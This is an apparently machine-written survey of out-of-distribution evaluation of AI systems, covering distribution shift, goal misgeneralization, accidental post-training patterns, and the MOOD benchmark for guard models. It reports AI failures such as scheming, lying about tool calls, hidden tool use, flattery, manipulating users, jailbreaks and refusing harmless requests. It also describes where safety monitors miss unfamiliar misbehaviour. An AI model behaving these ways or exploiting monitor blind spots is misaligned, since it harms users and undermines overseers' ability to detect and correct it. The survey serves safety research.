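# Out-of-distribution evaluation of AI systems: testing models on unfamiliar inputs and settings

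## What counts as out of distribution

Out-of-distribution evaluation tests an AI system on inputs and settings unlike those in its training data. A distribution here is the range of inputs and settings a system meets and how often each occurs. Developers usually test a machine-learning model by holding back a random part of a dataset, training on the rest and counting the errors on the held-back part. Because the split is random, this test measures how the model does on data like its training data. It reveals little about how the model will do with next year's users or with a tool that did not exist during training. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that learns from users in the United States and then serves other countries, where tastes differ.

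Much of the interest in out-of-distribution evaluation of language models comes from concern about safety. A model may help with a dangerous request, lie to the user or, when it works as an agent that operates software, cause damage directly. Developers train against the failures they know about, so the remaining ones may lie in conditions nobody foresaw. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, start from the premise that many safety failures arise in unfamiliar situations. Whether the premise holds depends on what "unfamiliar" means and on what one counts.

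### The reference distribution

In the textbook definition, a distribution shift exists when the joint distribution of inputs X and correct outputs Y differs between training and test. This is clear enough for a model with a single training set, but a language model has more than one. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, it learns from a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use tools. The evaluator's test set and the inputs from real users add two more distributions, and any two of the four may differ.

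An input is unfamiliar only relative to a particular distribution, called the reference distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as out of distribution (OOD) with respect to a given training stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance because its probability falls below a set threshold. The paper's example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may resemble plenty of text in the pretraining data but none of the instruction-following examples. If the model then fails, the problem is in how it follows instructions, not in its knowledge of code, and the two problems need different remedies.

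Feng and colleagues used post-training data as their reference for what counts as out of distribution. They studied guard models, which are separate classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe. They trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations, excluding seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lying about a failed software call. Some of these were surely familiar from pretraining, since flattery and lying are common on the web, but they argued that a model learns which behaviour counts as acceptable mostly in post-training. The results fit that view. On the excluded failures, the guard models had an average recall of 39%, meaning that they flagged 39% of the unsafe conversations. Broad pretraining was plainly not enough for them to detect these failures reliably, though low recall alone cannot show whether a failure was unfamiliar or merely hard to spot.

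Other purposes call for different reference distributions. For questions about factual knowledge, the obvious choice is the pretraining data, although developers seldom publish it. For questions about what users will experience, the deployment distribution matters most, and an unusual input is one that seldom occurs in use. An input can be common in one distribution and absent from another. For example, if a new tool becomes popular the week after a model's release, requests that involve it are common in deployment but absent from the post-training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of generalisation experiments, uses the term "locus" for the pair of stages between which a shift occurs. It also includes an "assumed shift" category for the many studies in which researchers assumed a shift without checking for one.

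### Three kinds of shift

Let P be the reference distribution and Q the distribution at test or in deployment. The joint probability of an input X and its correct output Y can be factored as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), where the bar means "given". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the standard kinds of shift by which factor changes between P and Q and which stays the same.

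Under **covariate shift**, P(X) ≠ Q(X) while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). The inputs change, but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, the messages in a teenager's inbox are very different from those a junk-mail filter was trained on if it learned from office mail, but an email about a fake lottery win is junk in both.

Under **label shift**, P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). Influenza, for example, causes the same symptoms in July as in January, but far more patients have it in January. Suppose that 80% of flu patients cough and 10% of other patients do. If 2% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has about a 14% chance of having it; if 20% have flu, the chance is 67%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that under label shift, which it calls "prior probability shift", P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) all change and only P(X | Y) stays the same. Similarly,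 when the share of malicious users rises, a borderline message screened by a guard model is more likely to be malicious.

Under **concept shift**, P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X), so the same input has a different right answer. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, the source of this example, confusingly calls this kind of shift "label shift", so the formulas are a safer guide than the names.

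The same work points out that adding the missing context to the input can often turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. Labelling the review "mascara", for example, removes the contradiction. This matters for language models because their input can include a description of the situation. Whether an agent may spend £500 depends on its permissions. If the instructions state those permissions, new permissions are just new inputs. If they don't, the same request has different right answers in different settings, and even a highly skilled agent can't know which one applies.

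### Shifts particular to language models and agents

A language model's input consists of standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of tools and whatever those tools return. Any of these can fall outside the reference distribution even when the user's request is ordinary.

Unfamiliar tools are the clearest example. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), the researchers configured safety measures for agents on 55 tasks in a file system and then tested them on eight other kinds of software, including a database, a shopping site and a code-hosting service. Overall, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded in 41.0% to 63.4% of cases, depending on the model. With the researchers' own method, the rate was 0.0% to 6.8%, so the protection carried over to tools it had not been configured on. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives theory and experiments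 that point the other way. The relation between a task and its *safe* execution can be more complex than the relation between a task and its execution, so an agent may perform a new task well but unsafely. Both results can be true because they concern different methods and tasks. Together they are a reason not to use "unfamiliar" to mean "unsafe", since only a test can establish whether an agent is unsafe on an unfamiliar input.

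A model's role can also shift. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts a chat assistant, whose harmful advice does nothing until a user acts on it, with an agent, which can do the harm itself. A narrower shift in role is a change in what the agent is authorized to do. The experiments in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) replaced a single overall allowance with a separate limit for each account, and the agent had to respect each limit even when the overall total left room. Safety training under the old rule still reduced profitable violations under the new one.

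A change of language can make a conversation unfamiliar without making it dangerous. Feng and colleagues therefore included 500 harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili to see how often a detector of unfamiliar inputs raises a false alarm. Length can also make a conversation unfamiliar. If post-training consisted mostly of short exchanges, the two-hundredth turn is unfamiliar even when every message in the conversation is ordinary. The number of agents can differ from training too. A model whose training conversations had one human partner may have to interact with dozens of other models and read messages that they wrote partly in response to its own. Zhao counts the protocol of interaction as part of the target distribution, and notes that this distribution can depend on the model's own behaviour.

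These changes also occur together. Wang and colleagues call a departure along several dimensions at once "compositional shift", as when a clinician asks about a new drug for a new population of patients. A model may handle Swahili, long conversations and an unfamiliar booking tool in three separate tests, but those results don't establish how well it would handle a long conversation in Swahili about a booking.

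### Rare inputs and inputs outside the reference

An input can be unfamiliar because it is rare in the reference distribution or because the reference contains nothing like it, and these two situations call for different reasoning. In mathematics, the region a distribution covers is called its support. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it as the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. The distribution edge is the region where the reference has few examples or none, so it includes both situations.

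The training data holds a little evidence about the right answer for a rare input, but none for an input outside the support. Zhao proves that no training method can guarantee correct answers there from the data alone. Suppose a set of inputs A has zero probability in training and positive probability in deployment, and two worlds agree on every input outside A but require opposite answers inside it. Both worlds produce the same training data, so a learner that sees only this data ends up with the same model in both, and in at least one of them the model is wrong on A. A guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar answers. Chen and Xia add that concept shift is undefined outside the support, because P(Y | X) has no fixed value where P has no mass. To fix this, they compare each test input with nearby inputs from the reference, which relies on the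 same sort of assumption through its measure of distance.

*Contextures* (2025) argues that pretraining sets are so large that test samples missing from them are very unlikely, and that it is therefore enough to study subpopulation shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also found true OOD data hard to define for heavily pretrained models. It instead trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and created OOD data by adding some. The *Contextures* view is plausible if it refers to broad topics and styles in pretraining data, but false if it refers literally to texts. It also doesn't apply when post-training data is the reference, as the seven kinds of failure that Feng and colleagues left out show.

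In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched a pretraining corpus of 334 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for sequences from 500 more recent human-written documents. The corpus lacked 5% of the two-token sequences and 98% of the ten-token sequences, and the longest match was 66 tokens. The documents were Reddit posts and scientific papers, and the corpus contains many of both. Long texts like these are therefore new word for word even when their genre is familiar.

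Whether an input is rare thus depends on how it is described, even when the description is more sophisticated than a string of words. Many detectors of unusual inputs convert each input into a list of numbers and look for points where the probability density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a reversible change of representation, which loses no information, can give any point any density. For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The point 0.95 has density 1.9 and the point 0.05 has density 0.1, so 0.05 looks unusual. If we record x⁴ instead of x, we must divide the density by the slope 4x³, which gives 1/(2x²), or about 0.55 for the first point and 200 for the second. Now 0.95 looks unusual, although the underlying data are the same.

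An evaluator therefore has to state the reference and also how the inputs are unusual, whether by topic, language, tool or length. Naming the dataset is not enough. In *DRAFT* (2026), a safety classifier trained on one benchmark of agent behaviour did well on a second. The paper attributes this to the close similarity of the recorded behaviour in the two, and describes the test as closer to in-distribution even though the datasets were different.

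### A high failure rate and a large share of failures

Suppose the reference and the description are settled, and a developer can sort 10 million conversations from deployment into unusual and ordinary ones. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A group's failure rate is the share of its cases in which the system fails. The failure rate over the whole deployment distribution is called the prevalence.

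| | Unusual | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 (1%) | 9,900,000 (99%) | 10,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.0149% |
| Failures | 500 | 990 | 1,490 |
| Share of all failures | 34% | 66% | 100% |

An unusual conversation is 50 times as likely to fail as an ordinary one. But ordinary conversations are 99 times as common, so they account for two thirds of the failures.

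The example separates two claims that are easy to run together:

- Failures are more frequent per case in unfamiliar conditions.
- Most failures happen in unfamiliar conditions.

In this example, the claim about frequency is true, but the claim about the majority is false. The premise that "many" failures occur in unusual situations is compatible with either, because 500 failures can be described as many.

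The claims also bear on different decisions. A tester who wants specimens of failure should look among the unusual conversations, where one turns up in every 200 on average, against one in 10,000 elsewhere. But a developer who repaired every unusual failure would still have 990 of the 1,490 left. (The count treats all failures as equally bad. If the unusual ones were much graver, they might deserve the effort anyway.)

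If a fraction p of cases is unusual and these fail r times as often as the rest, they account for pr / (pr + 1 − p) of all failures. This share exceeds half only when r is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 1%, for example, the unusual cases would have to fail more than 99 times as often as the ordinary ones. Comparing failure rates therefore cannot establish whether most failures come from unusual cases unless p is also known, and a purpose-built test set does not show how common unusual cases are in deployment.

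The share of failures that occur in unusual conversations also depends on how the developer defines "unusual". If the developer decides to count conversations beyond a certain length as unusual too, this might reclassify 200,000 conversations containing 400 failures. There would then be 300,000 unusual conversations with 900 failures, a rate of 0.3%, and 9.7 million ordinary ones with 590 failures, a rate of about 0.006%. The ratio between the rates would barely change, at 49 to 1, but 60% of the failures would now be in unusual conversations, even though the conversations and failures themselves were the same as before.

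## Why failures are expected where training examples are few

There are four main reasons to expect a higher failure rate at the edge of the training distribution. The training data may contain no example of a case. The examples it does contain may fit several rules, only one of which is right. They may also contain patterns that nobody meant to teach. Finally, developers may already have fixed the common failures, leaving mostly rare ones. These reasons lead to different predictions about where a system will fail, and each has its limits.

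### Thin coverage

Suppose a type of conversation makes up a fraction p of all conversations, and a developer draws n training examples independently from the same distribution. The probability that none of the examples is of that type is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Feng and colleagues built a labelled training set of about 85,000 conversations for their guard models. For a type that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, np is 0.85 at that size, so a random sample would have about a 43% chance of containing no example of it. For a sample as large as their separate set of 534,000 instruction-following examples, the chance would be about 0.5%.

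A type of conversation that occurs once in 100,000 hardly matters by itself, but there may be many such types. If 1,000 of them together make up 1% of conversations, a random training set of 85,000 conversations will lack about 427 of the types. Among 10 million conversations after release, about 43,000 will then belong to a type with no training example. Chance alone creates these gaps, without any distribution shift between training and deployment.

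A developer can estimate the total probability of the missing types, without being able to list them, by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once by n, the number of training examples. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It works because the chance that a type with probability p appears exactly once is about np × e^(−np). Dividing this by n gives p × e^(−np), the type's expected contribution to the missing probability. In the example, about 363 of the 1,000 rare types would appear once. If all other types are common, the estimate is 363/85,000, or 0.43%, which matches the 43,000 in 10 million.

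Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used the estimate to predict errors. They considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays is no help with the next person's, so a model that has never met the date can only guess or decline to answer. For a pretrained model that learns such facts from N examples, they proved that with a probability of at least 99%

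error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). δ measures the model's miscalibration, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training distribution. If s is 20% and N is 10 million, the error rate is at least 15% minus δ. As N grows, this lower bound approaches 19.5% minus δ.

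This prediction of failure applies only to patternless facts and to pretrained models, which are often well calibrated. Post-training can change the calibration, and a model that answers "I don't know" whenever it lacks the fact makes no errors.

Most of what a language model does follows patterns. Models read and write new sentences without trouble, even though Merrill and colleagues' search showed that most longer word sequences are missing from the pretraining data. A missing example leads to failure only when nothing else in the training data points to the right answer. A newly worded request for bomb-making instructions resembles many requests that the model has learned to refuse. But no amount of data about other companies settles whether an agent may delete files from a particular company's archive, just as other people's birthdays don't reveal when a particular person was born.

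### How far performance can fall

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from the distribution it learned from (the source) to another (the target). Let H be the class of classifiers that the training method can choose from. With a probability of at least 1 − η, every classifier h in H satisfies

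target error ≤ source error + ½d + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/η))/m] + λ

- The source error is the share of inputs from the source distribution that h gets wrong.
- The term ½d measures the distance between the distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source inputs and on some share of the target inputs. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d. It can be estimated from a sample of inputs without knowing the right answers.
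- The square root allows for error in that estimate. It depends on the number m of inputs from each distribution and on v, the VC dimension, which measures how rich the class H is.
- The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target distribution, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than on the source distribution, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus the errors of h* on the two distributions, which sum to λ. The square root appears because ½d has to be estimated.

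If the source error is 2%, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%, ignoring the sampling term. It could be 15%, but it could also be 2% or zero. A larger distance raises this limit but not necessarily the error itself, so the bound is consistent with failure in unfamiliar conditions but doesn't imply it.

The bound can also be too high to be useful. A linear classifier with 999 input features has a VC dimension of 1,000. With a million inputs from each distribution and η at 5%, the sampling term alone adds 68 percentage points to the bound. For language models with billions of adjustable parameters, the bound would exceed 100% at any realistic sample size.

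A small distance between training and deployment inputs does not guarantee success either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line between 0 and 1. The training inputs lie at 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on, and the right answer is always "no". The deployment inputs lie at 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on, and the right answer is always "yes". The learner has to pick a threshold and answer "yes" below it and "no" above it. A threshold close to zero is perfect in training but wrong on almost every deployment input, although each of these lies within 0.001 of a training input. The distance d is tiny here, but λ is close to 1.

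The paper proves that, for any learning method without labelled examples from deployment, neither a small distance nor a small λ alone guarantees success, even when the right answer for each input stays the same. An evaluator can check the distance by comparing inputs, but checking λ requires the right answers for deployment inputs. Evaluators therefore still need to test the system on new inputs that look like the old ones.

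### Ambiguous training data

A training set may contain plenty of examples and still not distinguish the right rule from others that fit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

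"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents that keep their abilities in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. It formally defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent's reward is low in the new setting and its behaviour is more probable under a mix of goal-pursuing agents than under a mix of policies that pursue no goal. In a small grid world, the paper calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. An agent that is merely lost can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm.

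The CoinRun agent had learned to move right rather than to run to the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed straight through it in all 114 cases. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned something different, since its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data had left unclear whether colour or shape mattered. Such ambiguity makes failure likely when the possible rules lead to different actions, but the ambiguity alone is not enough to predict which rule the system has learned.

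The failure can also be hard to see because it can look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because coins often lie in the way. The paper suggests that the remaining difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A few training examples that separate the candidate rules can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found them wherever they were placed.

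Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and its stand-in call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the stand-in then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no greater than ε, training can end with an agent that still pursues the stand-in. In their experiments with three maze games, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until these levels made up about 10% of training in two games and about 1% in the third. Together with the 2% figure from CoinRun, these results make it hard to say in advance how many examples are enough.

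They also tried favouring training levels in which the agent's score fell furthest short of the best possible. With this method, a share of 1% was enough in one of the games that otherwise needed 10%. The method makes rare cases common in training, so it needs some such cases to start from, or a way to create them.

In CoinRun's training data, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so either worked equally well as a goal. Systems also rely on features that are clearly less reliable than the intended one. In a standard example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Although shape always identifies the animal and background only usually does, the classifier uses both and does badly on cows in the desert. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and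 Neyshabur (2020) identified two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew concerns how hard the examples are to separate. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose training picks the smallest weights that put every example's score at least 1 from the boundary, on the correct side. On real images, these weights grow with the number of examples, so separating all the animals by shape alone takes large weights. Smaller weights are enough if the classifier uses the background for the many typical photographs and shape for the few unusual ones. If the background feature is +1 or −1 and R is the size of the weights needed for the unusual photographs divided by the size needed for all the photographs, the weight on the background lies between 1 − 2√R and 1/R − 1. If R is 1/16, the background's weight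 is at least 0.5. Swapping the background then changes an animal's score by at least 1, which is enough to move the closest examples to the boundary.

Statistical skew comes only from how many training examples of each kind there are. Training usually adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its current errors. At the first step, every example counts about equally. If the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs, this step increases the weight on the background by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for shape, in the simplest version of the task. Later steps can undo this, but they shrink as the errors shrink, and the background's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the influence remaining at step 1,000 doesn't halve until step 1,000,000.

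To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made a balanced dataset in which each image appeared once with a matching artificial cue and once with a misleading one. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. The duplicates added no new information and left the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the cue.

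The mathematical results cover linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and the researchers expect many other kinds of failure in deep networks on harder ones. One of their experiments shows how hard it can be to spot the feature a model uses as a stand-in for the right one. They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no link between tint and animal. A network's accuracy fell by at least 20% when every test image was green. They traced the fall to a correlation between the animal and the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would notice by looking at the pictures.

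### Accidental patterns in post-training data

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach something specific. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that a model also learns accidental differences between these datasets. For instance, if the prompts in a coding dataset happen to be unusually formal, the model may learn to answer formal language with code. They built one tool to find such failures and another to trace them to the data.

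The search tool, SURF, starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also uses a large set of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes new prompts, typically 360, each based on up to five of these attributes. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100, with a score above 70 meaning a clear failure. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and makes their attributes more likely to be picked in the next round. The researchers typically ran 15 of these searches in parallel, for up to 20 rounds.

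They applied SURF to leading models of late 2025 and to Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has published the model's training data. The table gives the percentage of failures among 75 final search results. "Task focus" means attending to a problem or instruction while ignoring other needs, such as the user's distress.

| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
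|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Task focus | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Needless mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

A figure of 100 means that all 75 prompts left at the end of a determined search produced a failure, so these figures don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. A zero may only mean that the search went badly. The failures were repeatable, though. When the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent.

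Many of the prompts were also ordinary. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It said no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts and to "2+5=7?" in none of 20. Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it involved invoices and vouchers. Users often make requests like these, so inputs that are common in deployment can still trigger failures caused by gaps in the training data.

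The tracing tool, TURF, first has a language model describe every training prompt and every training answer with ten attributes each, and it sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. Given a failed answer, it picks out the attributes most responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 most similar attributes among the training answers. It then counts which groups appear most often in the prompts paired with those answers. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failed prompt that belongs to the most common group.

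When Tülu 3 answered an elaborately worded question with unwanted code, TURF pointed to the formal vocabulary, which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of these uses come from a single coding dataset. Another failure came from the only 220 prompts, out of about 940,000, that teach Tülu 3 who made it. The model overgeneralized from these few examples and sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models as well.

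A match in the data doesn't prove a cause, so the researchers also retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3's training set includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these ask about false inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the correct answer is that he didn't. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Either removing the false-invention examples or adding questions about true inventions reduced such errors. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset also lowered the rate of wrong denials, so the failure depended on several parts of the data together.

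Tülu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. Models trained on data without the phrase never used it.

Later training and larger models did not reliably solve the problem. Reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's accidental habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which habits would strengthen. The habits were most consistent in the smallest of three model sizes, but all three had them.

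Placing unrelated exchanges before the question made Tülu 3 less likely to deny true inventions. Even when the added exchanges showed the model contradicting the user, it denied them less often than with no context. The researchers think the model probably learned the habit from short, bare questions, and that the added text made the input less like them. The model therefore made this error less often on less familiar input. The failure requires a question that closely resembles the training examples in form but calls for a different answer.

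The evidence about causes comes from Tülu 3. The commercial models' training data is private, so accidental patterns are a plausible but unproven explanation for their failures. The tests also used single questions rather than long conversations. Tracing starts from a failure that someone has already found, so it can show a developer what to repair but not what share of failures arise this way.

### Failures that survive testing

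Testing lets developers find and remove common failures before release, but it misses most rare ones. If a kind of failure occurs in a fraction q of conversations, a developer who examines n conversations will see it at least once with a probability of about 1 − e^(−nq).

Suppose a system has ten common kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 conversations, and 1,000 rare kinds, each occurring once in 10 million. In 10 million conversations, the common kinds would cause 10,000 failures and the rare kinds 1,000. The developer examines 50,000 conversations and completely fixes every kind of failure that appears in them. In the next 10 million conversations, the common kinds will cause 67 failures on average and the rare kinds 995. The system fails about a tenth as often as before, and the rare kinds now account for 94% of failures, up from 9%.

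This explanation comes closest to supporting the claim that most failures happen in unfamiliar conditions. But rare failures can also happen on common inputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that thousands of people ask every day may get a harmful answer once in 10 million times. Training meant to fix one failure can also cause another, again on ordinary inputs. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims about inventions from data meant to stop it from agreeing with false ones.

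Developers would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly after release, the likely reason is some difference between training and deployment. The difference may be a new kind of request, or only that nobody is watching any more. More training can't remove all such differences, because the world keeps changing after the training data is complete.

Sometimes, however, developers know about a failure and release the system anyway. Confident guessing by language models is a familiar example, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit. A model that guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. A developer who selects models by such scores will tend to keep the failure, even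 if it is common.

Other failures are too rare to show up before release. In the example above, each rare kind has only a 0.5% chance of appearing in the 50,000 test conversations, but after release it will appear about once in every 10 million conversations. This would happen even if the conversations before and after release came from exactly the same distribution, because there are far more of them after release.

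Harm can also come from interactions between agents that each behave safely alone. Suppose a thousand agents use the same online service, and each retries a failed request after one second. This is reasonable for one agent, and a test of one agent would find nothing wrong, but a thousand agents doing it may keep an overloaded service from recovering. The number of agents is unfamiliar here, even though every message each agent receives may be ordinary.

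## Where measured safety failures fall

Researchers have measured how AI systems do on new kinds of misbehaviour, misspelled questions, less common languages and very long conversations. Almost all of these studies test whether systems fail more often per case in unfamiliar conditions. The claim that most failures happen in those conditions is much harder to test.

### Guard models on new kinds of misbehaviour

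The most direct test of the frequency claim is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark Feng and colleagues released in May 2026. It tests guard models, and a failure is an unsafe conversation that the guard model doesn't flag. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many kinds of misbehaviour that it is hard to find one missing from their training data, so the researchers trained their own guard models and left out seven kinds.

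A guard model scores each conversation for how likely it is to be unsafe and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Flagging everything would give perfect recall but be useless, so the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations caused a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations flagged by their guard models, which all started from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

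| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With two OOD detectors | Any of six guard models | One guard model, six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90.8 | 91.1 | – | – |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
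| Lying about tools | 0.6 | 0.7 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

"Controlling" means subtly steering users towards choices that harm them, and "scheming" means that the model's written reasoning reveals a hidden malicious plan. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training.

On its own, the guard model flagged 90.8% of the familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 31.3% across the seven new kinds. (Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8% because they count the familiar set as an eighth kind.) Its miss rate was therefore about 7.5 times as high on the new kinds (69% versus 9%). This is good evidence that guard models fail more often in unfamiliar conditions.

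The range from 0% to 82.7% also shows that novelty alone doesn't make misbehaviour hard to spot. The researchers found a likely reason in the internal activity of a larger guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe, and the flattering and controlling ones lay near the same line. Insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools lay far from it. Some of these may be hard to detect even when familiar. The published results don't include a guard model that was both trained and tested on insecure code, so they don't show how much of the 0% is due to unfamiliarity.

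MOOD also measures whether a guard model detects misbehaviour, not how often a chat model misbehaves. In the flattery, scheming and controlling sets, the prompts come from the same source as the training data, and only the replies are unusual. Average recall was 56.6% on these three sets and 12.4% on the four with unusual prompts. But every conversation in the seven sets is unsafe by design, so MOOD can't show whether unusual requests make a chat model more likely to misbehave.

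Feng and colleagues also tried adding OOD detectors, which score how different a conversation is from the training data without judging whether it is safe. One detector used perplexity. It had a language model, trained on safe conversations, predict each new conversation token by token, and it gave a high score when the actual tokens were improbable. The other used the Mahalanobis distance. If a is the list of numbers that represents a conversation inside the guard model, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these lists for safe training conversations, the distance is

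√[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

A departure from the mean therefore counts for more in a direction in which the training conversations varied little.

The researchers multiplied the detector's score by a weight and added it to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without using the seven new kinds. With both detectors, average recall on the new kinds rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 29.9%, compared with 28.5% for one with 32 billion parameters and no detector. The detectors also caused many more false alarms on unusual but harmless conversations.

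The gain shows that some of the missed conversations were recognisably unlike the training data. The detectors had different strengths. Perplexity helped detect flattery, where much of the reply is unusual, but it didn't help detect an isolated lie about a tool, because averaging over the whole conversation masked the effect of the few improbable tokens.

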